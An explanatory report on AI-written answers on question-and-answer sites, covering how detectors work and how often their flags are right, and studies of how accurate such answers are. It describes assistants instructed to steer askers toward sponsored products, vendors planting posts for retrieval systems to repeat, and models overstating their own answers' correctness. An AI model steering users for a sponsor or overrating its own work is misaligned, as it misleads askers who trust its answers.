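# AI-written answers on question-and-answer sites: how reliable they are, how they promote products or conclusions, and how to check them

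## What AI-written answers are and what has to be judged about them

An AI-written answer is one written wholly or mostly by a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Such answers now appear on question-and-answer sites like Stack Exchange, Quora and Reddit, where members of the public have long answered one another's questions about software, health, travel and purchases. An answer counts as AI-written whether an automated account posts it or a person pastes it in from a chatbot.

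Many of these answers are right, but others contain errors, and some steer the asker. Steering means moving an asker toward a product, vendor or conclusion for reasons other than the asker's interest or the evidence, and it can happen unintentionally. The asker may be the person who posted the question or someone who finds the thread years later and acts on it.

### How the sites work

On a question-and-answer site, someone posts a question, other members write answers, and readers vote those answers up or down. On Stack Exchange, a network of single-subject sites, the person who asked can also mark one reply as the accepted answer to show that it solved the problem. The network's largest site is Stack Overflow, for programmers. Its chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, said in McKinsey's *Building trust to scale AI* that it had about 83 million questions and answers and roughly 100 million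 users.

Stack Overflow's *What is reputation?* explains how votes change a member's score, called reputation. An author gains 10 points when an answer is upvoted and 15 when it is accepted. A downvote takes 2 points from the author and 1 from the voter, and six spam or offensive flags on a post take 100 from its author. Members with high scores gain many of the tools moderators have. A high score built over hundreds of answers is decent evidence that a person knows the subject. It is much weaker evidence that any single answer is right, since voters may not have tried the solution and acceptance shows only that it worked for one person on one machine.

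Reddit is more loosely organized, into communities called subreddits that each have their own rules. It relies on volunteer moderators to enforce them, according to Morningstar's company profile, *Reddit Inc*. Users vote on comments, but most subreddits don't mark an accepted answer. Reddit (2026) told investors in July that it reached more than half a billion people a week.

People may recommend their own products on Stack Overflow, within limits. According to Stack Overflow's *How to not be a spammer*, anyone who mentions their own product must disclose the affiliation in the post itself, and the product may feature in some of their answers but not all of them. Members tend to vote down overt self-promotion or flag it as spam. But when an answer contains no disclosure, a moderator who reads it cannot tell whether it came from an independent user or an employee who did not disclose the affiliation.

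These safeguards also need people to read, vote and object, and there are now fewer occasions for that on Stack Overflow. Programmers posted 1,304 new questions there in July 2026, compared with about 207,000 in March 2014, according to *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu. It attributes the decline to AI tools and to the site's strictness, which had led members to close or downvote nearly half of new users' questions. The company interprets the change differently in a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). In it, a senior executive reported that 64% of surveyed developers visit less often for simple questions, and that developers also come to the site to verify answers they got from an AI.

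### Three routes to the asker

In the most familiar case, somebody copies the question into a chatbot and posts the result under their own name, or writes a bot that does this automatically. Stack Overflow has banned AI-written answers since 2022, while Microsoft permits them on its support forum, Microsoft Q&A, if the poster names the AI service. In June 2026 Stack Overflow opened a separate site where AI agents, models that carry out tasks by running programs, post to one another. According to Stack Overflow (2026), an agent that has solved a new problem drafts a post and is instructed to show it to its human owner before publishing. The owner's reputation backs the agent's. On an ordinary thread, the asker sees only a username, a score and the text, and can't tell whether the poster tested the answer or even read it.

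Sites also generate answers themselves. Stack Overflow's tool is called AI Assist, and Stack Overflow (2025) sets out how it works:

1. The system searches for existing answers across the Stack Exchange sites.
2. It pulls the top results and credits their authors.
3. A language model audits those results for completeness and alternatives and, where it finds a gap, fills it from its own training.

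The last step matters to the asker because a reply that opens with quotations from experienced programmers may continue with material that no programmer has looked at. DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers* describes a more cautious Stack Exchange experiment, in which the AI-written answer stayed hidden until members with a reputation of at least 50 approved it. It then appeared under the name of an answer bot.

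Reddit's equivalent, Reddit Answers, launched in December 2024. The company described it, in a statement quoted by Social Media Today, as offering curated summaries of relevant conversations, with links to the posts behind them. Reddit has since merged the feature with its main search, which 80 million people use each week, according to Search Engine Land's *Reddit says 80 million people now use its search weekly* (2026). Reddit Answers has given unsafe advice even though it draws on real people's posts. 404 Media's *Reddit's AI Suggests Users Try Heroin* reported that it had suggested heroin and kratom, a herbal extract, to people interested in pain management. A user came across the advice beside a thread in a subreddit for family doctors, whose moderators could not switch the feature off. In *Also, Quora Lies* (December 2024), the font expert Thomas Phinney collected some of the wrong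 answers Quora's bot had given about the history of typefaces, including one on how Times differs from Times New Roman.

An asker may also get an answer without opening the site, because an outside assistant such as ChatGPT or Google's AI Mode can fetch posts from Reddit or Stack Overflow and write its own answer from them. Reddit has licensing deals with Google and OpenAI that let them show its posts in their products or train models on them, according to Data Phoenix's *Reddit began testing Answers, an AI-powered conversational search interface*. Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025) called Reddit a key information source for language models and found that corporate communications teams were taking an interest in it for that reason. Some marketers run promotional campaigns there while posing as ordinary users.

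This route seems to be taking readers away from the original threads. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, says Google's AI products are a cause of falling visits from search (Southern, 2026, *Reddit CEO Says Google's AI Mode 'Does Not Drive Traffic'*). The company warned in October that its daily audience of 130 million could shrink by a low-double-digit percentage before the end of the year if the decline continued (Rijo, 2026, *Reddit ad revenue gains 54% to $847m as daily users stall*). Huffman is explaining his own company's loss of visits, and a change in how Google ranks pages could cause a similar drop. Still, people who read only the assistant's version don't see the votes or the comments further down, such as a warning that a fix has stopped working.

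### How a language model produces an answer

A language model computes a probability for each token, a word or piece of a word, that could come next in a text. The system picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The probabilities come from training, first on a very large body of text and then on examples and ratings of good answers. Anything the model learned about the price of a backup tool, for example, is spread across billions of numerical settings, with no price list to look up and no date attached.

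In retrieval, an AI system fetches web pages and adds their text to the model's input. The model still writes token by token, but the fetched text changes which tokens are likely. Retrieval helps a great deal with prices and version numbers that changed after training. It also brings the pages' errors into the answer, and the model can misreport an accurate page. Some agents can run a command before recommending it, which is a better check than memory or retrieval, but the finished answer may not show whether the agent ran it.

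Smooth wording doesn't show that an answer is true. A sentence with last year's price in it is as grammatical as one with this year's. When people wrote all the answers, a clear and detailed reply was at least some sign that its author had taken trouble, and people who take trouble over a subject often know it. A model produces clear and detailed prose with almost no effort, whether or not the content is right. Stack Overflow's *What is this site's policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence* warns of answers that look plausible but are completely wrong, and of cited sources that are irrelevant or do not exist. A user of the answer bot on the support forum of Discourse, a maker of forum software, said that the bot answered clearly and with confidence, and that they weren't sure how to recognise bad information from it.

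### An invented example: Vendor A

Suppose the following question appears on a site for small businesses. The product, its maker and every fact about them are fictional.

> We are a design office with six laptops and one file server, about 2 TB of drawings in all. Nobody here is an IT person. What backup should we use so that ransomware can't wipe us out? We can spend about $50 a month.

An hour later an account with little history posts this reply, which a language model wrote:

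> For an office your size, Vendor A is the best choice. It encrypts your files before they leave your machines, keeps deleted files for 90 days, and locks every backup so that ransomware cannot change it. The Team plan costs $40 a month and covers up to ten computers, including servers. In independent tests, Vendor A restored 1 TB in under three hours, about twice as fast as its competitors. Free tools are risky for a business because nobody is responsible when a restore fails. I moved our own office to Vendor A last year and we haven't lost a file since. Once it's installed on each machine with the default settings on, you're protected.

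The answer looks good because it fits the budget, addresses the worry about ransomware, and ends with instructions a non-expert can follow. The asker knows nothing else about where it came from.

### Four separate questions

Readers who distrust an answer like this one tend to treat "it's AI", "it's wrong" and "it's an advert" as the same complaint. Each needs different evidence, and an answer can fail on any one of the following points and pass on the rest.

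- Did a language model write it? A model can explain correctly how to show hidden files on a laptop, name no product, and give steps that the asker can try in ten seconds. The only fault in that answer is that some sites forbid it.
- Is it correct? A retired engineer with nothing to sell can recommend a setting that the manufacturer removed two versions ago. The asker opens the menu and finds it gone.
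- Does it favour someone? An employee of Vendor A can write five true, checkable sentences about the product without any help from AI, and leave out that the office's existing storage subscription already includes backup.
- Can the asker verify it? "Our drive of this model died after three years" may be an honest and accurate report from a disinterested person. No reader can check it.

A thread on Meta Stack Exchange, where users discuss the network's rules, shows why AI authorship, promotion and correctness have to be judged separately. In *If all of a user's many answers promote the same thing*, a member described an account whose answers appeared to be AI-generated and all promoted one product. Because the account disclosed its affiliation and the product seemed relevant to the questions, the posts were not spam under one rule, but they might be under another, which says that only some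 of a person's answers should concern their own product. The member could report the uncited AI text as plagiarism but still wanted to know whether the promotion itself broke the rules. One commenter leaned toward writing to the moderators with an explanation, which seems sensible because neither rule depends on whether the answers were correct.

An AI-written answer can favour a vendor for several reasons. The model may show a vendor preference, meaning that it names some vendors more often than the question warrants without anyone having paid for it. The answer may result from sponsored steering, where the operator of an AI assistant has instructed it to promote a product. Or the answer may repeat a planted post, which a vendor or its agent wrote to look like an independent user's opinion and which a retrieval system then picked up. Any of these could produce the sentence "Vendor A is the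 best choice", and so could a fair comparison of the products on the market.

### Documents about the product and records about the answer

Two kinds of documentation would help settle these questions. A primary document is the original record of a fact, such as a manual, specification, price list, trial report, dataset or law. A provenance record describes how an answer came about, including the model, the prompt, the pages retrieved, the poster and any payment.

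Primary documents would settle many of the claims in the Vendor A answer. The price list gives the cost of the Team plan and would show whether it covers servers. The manual should give the retention period for deleted files and show whether the ransomware lock is on by default, which matters to a reader who has just been told that the default settings are enough. Checking the claim about restore speed requires the test report and the name of whoever ran the test, because a vendor's own page is poor evidence that the vendor is faster than its rivals. A reader can make these checks without knowing who wrote the answer, but they take time. Stack Overflow said the idea behind its site for agents was that plausible answers have become easy to generate, while finding out which ones work in real use has not.

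Records of where an answer came from are usually missing, and those that exist are partial. Microsoft's rule tells readers which AI service was used, AI Assist lists the posts it drew on, and an affiliation notice identifies an interest if the poster is honest. An asker reading an ordinary forum post will hardly ever see the prompt, and the text doesn't show whether anyone was paid. For example, a language model has no office, so the claim about moving "our own office" to Vendor A can't describe the model's own experience. The poster may have added the sentence from real experience, the model may have made it up because satisfied customers write that way, or someone may have asked for a testimonial in the prompt. Vendor A's manual can't show which of these happened.

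For this reason, a motive is much harder to show than an error. If the price list gives $60 for the Team plan, anyone can confirm that the answer has the wrong price. The error makes the product look cheaper than it is, but it doesn't show that anybody intended this, since a model working from an old price would make the same error. Showing intent would take the instructions or payment records, and the people who hold them have little reason to publish them.

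## Finding out whether an answer was written by AI

The chance that a language model wrote a particular answer depends heavily on the site, so it helps to know how common such answers are there. To find out, researchers usually run a large sample of answers through a detector, software that estimates from the wording whether a model wrote a text, and count the answers it flags. The count includes human answers flagged by mistake, and these errors matter most on sites where AI-written answers are rare.

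### How common AI-written answers are

*The Double-edged Effect of Banning Generative AI on Online Question-and-Answer Communities* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) contains the earliest count for Stack Exchange. A detector labelled 3.6% of about 230,000 answers from the first four months after ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 as AI-written. The rate fell sharply in the communities that banned AI-written answers and rose slightly in the others.

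*Where Language-Model Vocabulary Rose on Stack Exchange* (Liu, 2026) tracked 56 words that language models overuse, such as "crucial", "ensure" and "furthermore", in 3.8 million answers on 170 sites from January 2019 to March 2024. It left out Stack Overflow, which would have dominated the results. From the second quarter of 2023, use of the listed words was about 14% above its earlier trend. For comparison, Liu drew 1,000 lists of ordinary words with similar frequencies, and the list that rose most gained about 7%.

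The rise varied widely between sites. On the third of sites where people edited answers least, the words rose about 29% compared with the ordinary ones, and on the most edited third they didn't change. They rose most on small product and technology sites such as Magento and Monero, and stayed flat on Skeptics and Role-playing Games. The same pattern appears among answers that nobody ever edited, so it doesn't seem to come from editors cleaning up AI text. The rise was smaller on sites where authors revise their own answers more often. Perhaps people who keep their answers up to date had less use for a chatbot, though Liu couldn't test that.

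The 14% rise in these words can't be converted into a share of answers written by models, because Liu had no data on who used a model and some people may have picked up the words from reading chatbots. The words also can't show whether AI wrote a particular answer, since 5.6% of answers already contained at least one of them in 2021 and 2022.

The best-known figures for Quora, Reddit and the blogging site Medium end in 2024. In *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?* (2024), Sun, Zhang and colleagues trained a detector and ran it on about 2.4 million posts. They also measured its false positive rate, the share of human-written texts it wrongly marks as AI-written.

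| Site | Flagged, January 2022 | Flagged at the end | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora answers | 2.06% | 38.95% (October 2024) | 1.36% |
| Medium articles | 1.77% | 37.03% (October 2024) | 1.82% |
| Reddit comments | 1.31% | 2.45% (July 2024) | 1.70% |

In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) examined 51 subreddits from 2022 to 2024, using only texts of at least 250 tokens and a very strict detection threshold of 0.99. AI text was marginal overall. The flagged share of comments peaked at 8.46% in r/teenagers in February 2023 and at 6.33% in r/askscience that July. Some of the flagged text in r/teenagers was repetitive, unpunctuated and older than ChatGPT. The researchers attribute it to earlier text generators, though teenagers may have written it themselves. Lowering the threshold to 0.95 doubled the overall estimate, so these figures are cautious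 and depend a good deal on the threshold.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, compared average detector scores in 2021–22 with those in 2024–25 instead of using a threshold. The share of AI-written posts rose 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities, such as those for legal and technical help, than in hobby communities. Comments, where Reddit's answers appear, showed no such extra rise, but this is limited evidence because the detectors often failed on comments. The main detector could barely distinguish human comments from those of three of the four models tested, and a second detector reliably recognized comments from only two of the four. The comparison would also miss any increase of equal size in both kinds of community.

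The most recent estimate covers the whole web. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 24% of crawlable pages contained text that a model had written or edited in August 2026, after correcting for AI text that detectors miss and human text they wrongly flag. The share was 11.6% on the most central sites, those with the most links from other well-linked sites, and 27.5% on the least central. The overall share had been growing by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. Quora and Reddit may not have followed the same trend, but a 2024 share for either could now be well out of date.

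### How detectors work

Some detectors measure how predictable the wording is. They pass the text through a language model and record the probability that the model gave to each token. Model-written text tends to contain more of the likely tokens, so a high average probability counts as a sign of AI. Fast-DetectGPT, which both of the later Reddit studies used, also allows for the fact that some passages are easier to predict than others. Its score is

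(L − E) / S

where L is the log-probability of the actual text, E is the value to expect if the model had chosen the tokens itself, and S is the usual spread around that value. Another detector, Binoculars, compares the results from two language models.

Other detectors are classifiers, programs trained on many texts labelled human or AI to tell the two groups apart. Pangram, a widely used commercial detector, works this way. A classifier may learn any difference between the groups, including differences in formality or fluency that aren't necessarily connected with who wrote the text.

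Either kind produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as AI-written. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) warns that a score of 80% doesn't mean that a model wrote 80% of the text. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026), Pangram and another commercial detector, GPTZero, rarely gave an "AI" label to essays from before ChatGPT. Both made more mistakes when the researchers also counted "mixed" labels, and Pangram made many more.

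### Short, edited and non-English text

A short answer gives a detector little to average. Ten tokens can easily look unusually predictable by chance, while two hundred rarely will. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out the effect for detectors that average a score over tokens. Suppose a threshold gives a false positive rate α on texts of n₀ tokens. If the average score of human text stays the same at every length, the rate at n tokens is

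1 − Φ(z √(n/n₀))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the point with a share α of that distribution above it. A threshold that wrongly flags 1% of human texts at 200 tokens will flag about 5% at 100 tokens and 12% at 50.

In tests on real text, Binoculars wrongly flagged 29% of human passages at 10 tokens when its threshold was set to wrongly flag 5% at 200 tokens. A simpler detector wrongly flagged fewer human passages when they were short, because it scored them as less predictable, but it missed nearly all the AI text. Resetting the threshold for each length fixed the false positives, but even Binoculars, the best of the three detectors tested, then found only 29% of AI passages at 100 tokens and 59% at 200. The invented Vendor A reply is between those two lengths, at about 115 words, or roughly 150 tokens. Commercial detectors may do better, but *Measuring Generative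 AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) notes that Pangram also works best on more than 100 words of complete sentences.

Human editing also changes detectors' results. For *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) obtained 135,389 academic documents by non-native English writers, each in its original form and in a version revised by a professional editor. On the documents from before ChatGPT, 13 freely available detectors had false positive rates from 0% to 100%. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's rate from 25% to 32% and lowered MAGE's from 17% to 8%. An honest poster who asks a friend to correct their English could therefore look more or less suspicious depending on which detector a moderator uses.

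A detector's verdict may be worthless in a language it wasn't built for. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026) found that one public detector flagged 81.4% of human-written Kazakh passages as AI-written and rated human text as more machine-like than machine text. Visokay and colleagues ran Binoculars only on English pages because it had found just 15% of the AI text in their non-English test set. Translation causes a different problem. Someone may write an answer in Portuguese from their own knowledge, then post an English version worded by a chatbot. Pangram's documentation treats AI translations as outside the detector's scope.

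Differences between groups of writers can be much smaller than these. In *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), an old OpenAI detector flagged 1.9% of Reddit posts by people who were probably autistic, against 1.5% of other posts. Some of the flagged posts may really have been AI-written.

### The newest tests

The best detectors and general-purpose models are now very good at recognizing AI writing in long English texts. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, December 2026) tested whether models could tell from a single text who had written it. Gemini 4 Carbon and the detector Pangram 4.1 each found 97% of fully AI-written texts. Out of 9,687 English texts known to be human, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. One of the researchers works at Pangram. Models were less accurate when a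 person had supplied the ideas and a model had written or polished the prose. The leading ones recognized the AI wording in about 80% of such texts.

So an asker can get a useful opinion on whether AI wrote a long answer by pasting it into a leading chatbot. The choice of chatbot matters. GPT-4o, from 2024, judged the prose correctly only 55% of the time, little better than guessing. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a current model that anyone can download, wrongly flagged about 14% of fully human texts. The test texts were also quite unlike most forum answers. They averaged 751 words and were largely essays, reviews, news, fiction and academic writing.

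Results on forum posts are mixed. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) reports that Pangram and GPTZero correctly classified all of 200 human texts and 200 AI texts, including Reddit posts. With a sample of only 200 human texts, though, the detectors could still have a false positive rate of up to about 1.5%.

*SOGPTSpotter* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for GPTZero on Stack Overflow answers. GPTZero was right 80% of the time and missed a quarter of the ChatGPT answers. The published scores imply that it also wrongly flagged about 14% of the human answers. The researchers had made the task harder by telling ChatGPT to imitate a human tone and add filler words. Their own tool has ChatGPT answer the same question and measures how closely the suspect answer resembles ChatGPT's. It was right 97.7% of the time, although it struggled with short ChatGPT answers and sometimes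 flagged human answers that were mostly code. Moderators removed 47 live posts after the tool flagged them, but they couldn't know for certain whether AI had written them.

### How often a flag is right

A low false positive rate can still produce many false accusations if most answers are human-written. Suppose 2.5% of the answers on a site are AI-written, close to the share Sun and colleagues flagged on Reddit. Assume the detector catches 98% of them and has the 1.7% false positive rate they measured there. Of 10,000 answers, 250 are AI-written, and the detector flags 245 of those. It also flags 166 of the 9,750 human-written answers, so only about 60% of its flags are correct.

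In general, if p is the share of AI-written answers, s the share of them that the detector catches and f its false positive rate, the fraction of flags that are right is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

| AI-written share | False positive rate | Right flags per 10,000 | Wrong flags per 10,000 | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38% (Quora, 2024) | 1.4% | 3,724 | 87 | 98% |
| 2.5% (Reddit, 2024, as flagged) | 1.7% | 245 | 166 | 60% |
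| 0.8% (Reddit, 2024, corrected) | 1.7% | 76 | 169 | 31% |

The last row is included because the detector flagged 2.45% of Reddit comments, some of them wrongly. Subtracting the expected wrong flags gives a true share of (2.45 − 1.70) / (98 − 1.70), or about 0.8%, which would mean that fewer than a third of the flags were right. This correction is uncertain because the detector flagged only 1.31% of Reddit comments in January 2022, before ChatGPT. Using that as the false positive rate gives a true share of 1.2%, with nearly half the flags right. The same correction barely changes the Quora estimate.

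The choice of detector can matter even more. If 2.5% of answers are AI-written, about 12% of the answers GPTZero flags would be AI-written, based on its error rates in the Stack Overflow test. For Gemini 4 Carbon, the share would be more than 99%, based on the error rates Desai and colleagues measured. A moderator can't assume Gemini 4 Carbon would be that reliable on an 80-word answer, because nobody measured it on answers like that.

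These calculations apply to an answer picked at random, but moderators usually check answers that already look odd. If a moderator estimates from an account's behaviour that there is a 30% chance AI wrote an answer, a flag from the Reddit detector raises that chance to about 96%. This assumes that the moderator and the detector rely on separate evidence. A moderator who became suspicious because the prose was stiff and formal learns less from a detector that reacts to the same stiffness.

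### What human readers notice

Most people are bad at recognizing AI-written text. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) cites experiments in which 4,600 participants judged AI-written personal profiles with 50–52% accuracy, and others in which training raised accuracy only to about 55%. The studies collected in *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), which also covers other kinds of AI content, mostly report accuracy between 28% and 78%. In a November 2026 experiment reported in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers correctly identified 67.3% of the human posts but only 43.0% of the AI-altered ones. They tended to assume that a person had written the posts.

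*Beyond Detection* (2026) describes research in which people who regularly used language models for writing were much better at spotting AI text, even when it had been paraphrased or the model was told to sound human. They looked at originality, clarity and formality as well as particular words. A moderator who uses chatbots every day may well have the same skill, though short forum answers give them less text to judge.

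Moderators also look at the account and check what the answer refers to. The Reddit moderators interviewed for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing* (2023) thought that their methods mostly worked but took a lot of time. Most also used automated tools that they knew to be unreliable, a practice that Liu notes Stack Exchange told its own moderators to give up in May 2023. The common signs differ a good deal in value:

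- Posting speed is strong evidence when it forms a pattern. Hardly anyone can type a 400-word answer two minutes after the question appears, and ten such answers in an hour on unrelated subjects are difficult to explain otherwise. A single fast answer may be something the author had written earlier, and anyone can avoid suspicion by waiting.
- Uniform structure means little in one answer, because plenty of people write an introduction, numbered steps and a summary. It means more when an account's older answers were short and untidy and every recent one follows the same plan. La Cava and colleagues found that about 2% of active users had produced all the flagged text, which is a good reason to read an account's history.
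- Repetition and stock phrases are weak signs. One Reddit moderator described AI text as making the same point over and over, but people do that too.
- A tone that doesn't suit the community can be informative to someone who knows the place well. Newcomers get the tone wrong as well, so it works better for established accounts.
- Invented references are the best evidence that a single answer can offer. Ma and colleagues give the example of a ChatGPT answer recommending "git delete commit", a command that doesn't exist. People misremember titles and links stop working, so it's worth searching before accusing anyone. A complete citation to an article that never existed is much harder to put down to human error. Real references prove little, because a model with retrieval can cite real pages.

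An invented reference is also a reason to distrust the answer, whoever wrote it.

### What a positive result leaves open

Proof that a model wrote the text doesn't show that the answer is wrong or why someone posted it. The ideas may still be a person's, since an engineer who knows the answer can ask a chatbot to tidy up the English. The leading models in the December 2026 test could often identify whether a person or a model had supplied the ideas, as well as which had written the prose, but a person's ideas can also be wrong.

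A detector also can't show whether someone was paid to post an answer. A vendor can pay a person to write one by hand, so an answer labeled human-written may still be paid promotion.

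## Estimating how likely an AI-written answer is to be right

A reasonable first estimate of how likely an answer is to be right is how often similar answers have been right. Researchers have measured this by giving models real forum questions and asking experts to grade the replies. The results vary so much with the model's age and the kind of question that a single error rate for all AI-written answers would be of little use.

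### ChatGPT on Stack Overflow in 2023

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh and colleagues, 2023) found errors in 52% of the answers that the free version of ChatGPT gave to 517 Stack Overflow questions. The sample had similar numbers of conceptual, how-to and debugging questions, some popular and some obscure, from before and after ChatGPT's release. Two researchers checked the answers sentence by sentence against the accepted answers, official documentation and other online sources, which took about 216 hours.

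The researchers counted an AI answer as correct only if it had no false statement, no misunderstanding of the question, no faulty code and no misused term, so an answer with a working fix failed if its explanation misused one term. They didn't mark the human answers in the same way, so there is no equivalent human figure to compare with the 52%.

The most common fault was misunderstanding the question, which occurred in 54% of the wrong answers. False statements appeared in 36% and faulty code in 28%. Of the code errors, 48% were faulty logic, 39% were wrong or invented library functions, and only 2% were syntax errors, which a computer usually rejects at once.

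Kabir and colleagues then asked 12 programmers, most of them students, to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones. The researchers had picked eight questions, including five that ChatGPT had got wrong. The programmers could search the web and run the code, but they had only 20 minutes and got through about five questions each. They preferred ChatGPT's answer 35% of the time and missed its errors 39% of the time. When they preferred a wrong answer, they said it was because the answer was comprehensive and well worded. The percentages are rough because only 12 people took part, but even these programmers, who were able to check the answers, missed many errors.

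The model in that test was GPT-3.5, and the 52% figure is now out of date. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (November 2026) reports that ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra solved nine open research conjectures in geometric analysis. A model that can do that is unlikely to get half of ordinary programming questions wrong.

Long answers will still contain errors more often than short ones, for a simple reason. If an answer makes n separate claims, each has a chance q of being right, and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole answer is right is

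qⁿ

The invented Vendor A reply makes about eight checkable claims. If each is 95% likely to be right, the reply has about a 66% chance of being free of errors. If each is 99% likely, the chance is about 92%. Errors tend to cluster, because one outdated page can spoil several claims at once, so the true chance may be somewhat higher. An asker usually depends on only two or three of the claims, so it makes sense to judge only those.

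### Newer models on programming questions

Answers from 2026 models have different faults. In *When LLMs Over-Answer*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave each of 363 Stack Overflow questions about languages used to design chips to one of four models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1, DeepSeek-V4 or Qwen3.5). Nineteen hardware engineers then compared each model's answers with the accepted ones.

| | AI-written answer | Accepted human answer |
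|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 65.7% | 4.4% |
| Padded with unneeded background or summaries | 69.1% | 5.8% |
| Preferred for readability | 58.3% | 35.1% |

"Redundant" here mostly means that the model offered several solutions where the human expert gave one. Someone who can test each suggestion in a simulator loses some time. A beginner who can't tell the suggestions apart may pick the wrong one, even though the answer includes the right one.

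Hu and colleagues also found that 49% of the AI-written answers didn't fully cover the accepted answer (41.3% covered part of it and 7.7% missed it entirely). A programming problem often has more than one solution, and the researchers warn against counting a mismatch as an error. An answer may leave out the accepted fix but contain another that works, or include the accepted fix but add something false.

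The engineers could see which answer came from a model, which may have made them quicker to call it padded. If anything, this makes their preference for the AI-written answers' readability more striking. All the questions came from a public archive, so the models' training data may also have included some of the accepted answers, which would make the models look more reliable than they are.

An answer can also solve the stated problem but miss a more serious one. *Do LLMs Consider Security?* (Sajadi, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a programmer whose script added stray characters to the end of each web address. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 all explained the cause and gave a correct one-word fix. None of them mentioned that the same line also switched off the check that a website is genuine, which would let an attacker intercept the traffic.

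Across 300 questions that contained insecure code, the three models warned about the flaw only 12.6% to 40% of the time, depending on the model and the set of questions. People do not reliably notice such flaws either, and the researchers drew half of the questions from those where nobody on Stack Overflow had pointed out the problem. When the models did warn, they usually explained the cause, the possible attack and the fix more fully than human answerers had.

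GPT-4 dates from 2023 and the other two models from 2024, so the rates are probably out of date. In a smaller trial, adding a phrase such as "Address security vulnerabilities" to the prompt produced more warnings, but readers of a pasted answer can't tell whether the poster included such a phrase.

### Questions that nobody had answered

Old questions without answers are a harder test. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with about three million unanswered questions on 80 Stack Exchange sites. They kept those that were at least two years old, had attracted many views and votes, and had no answers at all. Language models and then human reviewers removed the vague and easy ones, which left 500, nearly four-fifths of them in science and mathematics.

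Such questions have no answer key, so the researchers built an automatic checker that repeatedly tested each answer's facts, logic and relevance. Models' answers to 144 questions passed. Human experts managed to check 91 of these questions and found correct answers to 10, six of them in mathematics. Many of the wrong answers cited nonexistent references that the checker had missed.

That 11% success rate was measured after the screening. The best checker in the study did better on a separate set of hard questions with known solutions, but only 40% of the answers it passed were right. Simple checks did worse, and models tended to overrate answers from models in their own family. If a chatbot says its own answer to a hard question is correct, that is therefore only weak evidence that it is.

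The scores had hardly changed by June 2026, when the leaderboard on UQ's *About Unsolved Questions* still showed ten solved questions. OpenAI's o3 Pro had solved the most, with four. GPT-5 had the most answers that passed the automatic checker, 88 of 500, but no person had confirmed any of them. Nobody had entered a model released in 2026. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) criticizes the project as a measure of progress because some questions are ambiguous, the checkers are fragile and the results depend on volunteers. The leaderboard therefore reflects the amount of human checking as much as the models' ability, and it probably understates what current models can do by a wide margin.

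The November 2026 conjecture test used a current model, and its results were better but still mixed. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 conjectures, estimating that it had at least a 50% chance of solving each one. Eight turned out to have been solved already. If the model's estimates had been accurate, it should have solved about half or more of the other 92, but it solved nine. It also answered two more correctly as worded, but only because the wording left out a necessary condition. The model was far too confident about what it could solve, though the few answers it produced were correct for the problems as worded. Forum questions are often loosely worded too, and a literally correct answer then doesn't help the person asking.

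### Health questions

The early evidence on health was about which replies evaluators preferred. *Leveraging Generative AI and Large Language Models* summarizes a 2023 study in which Ayers and colleagues compared ChatGPT's and physicians' replies to 195 patient questions on Reddit. Health professionals preferred ChatGPT's replies in 78.6% of 585 evaluations and rated them higher for quality and empathy. Evaluators can prefer a long, kind reply even when it contains a mistake, so later researchers have scored accuracy and safety separately.

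*Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* (Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues, 2026) compared replies from physicians, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to the 50 newest health questions on the subreddit r/AskDocs on one day in June 2025. The physician's reply to each question was the most upvoted one from a user whom moderators had tagged as a physician. Four doctors then rated all 150 replies in ten areas. For each model, they agreed that the reply was accurate in more than 90% of their ratings, and did the same for safety. The physicians' replies received significantly more negative ratings than the models' replies in every area except references, where the ratings were similar.

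This is strong evidence that the AI-written replies were good, but weaker evidence that the physicians were bad. The raters started each score at the bottom and raised it only if the reply met the criteria, so a doctor who wrote only "get that looked at today" would lose marks for what the reply left out. The researchers included the Reddit replies as examples of what the public can find, not as a measure of how well doctors perform. The raters also weren't told which model had written a reply, but a two-line Reddit comment is easy to tell from a chatbot's.

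A Korean study of an older model supports the same conclusion. *Effects of a Personalized Retrieval-Augmented Generation Chatbot on Information Needs* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 60 of the most viewed questions on a forum for kidney patients. Kidney doctors, pharmacists and dietitians each rated the answers in their own field from 1 to 5. GPT-4o averaged 3.60 for accuracy, and the forum's own answers averaged 2.49. Both scores are low enough to worry someone on dialysis. The model did worst on diet, which these patients ask about most.

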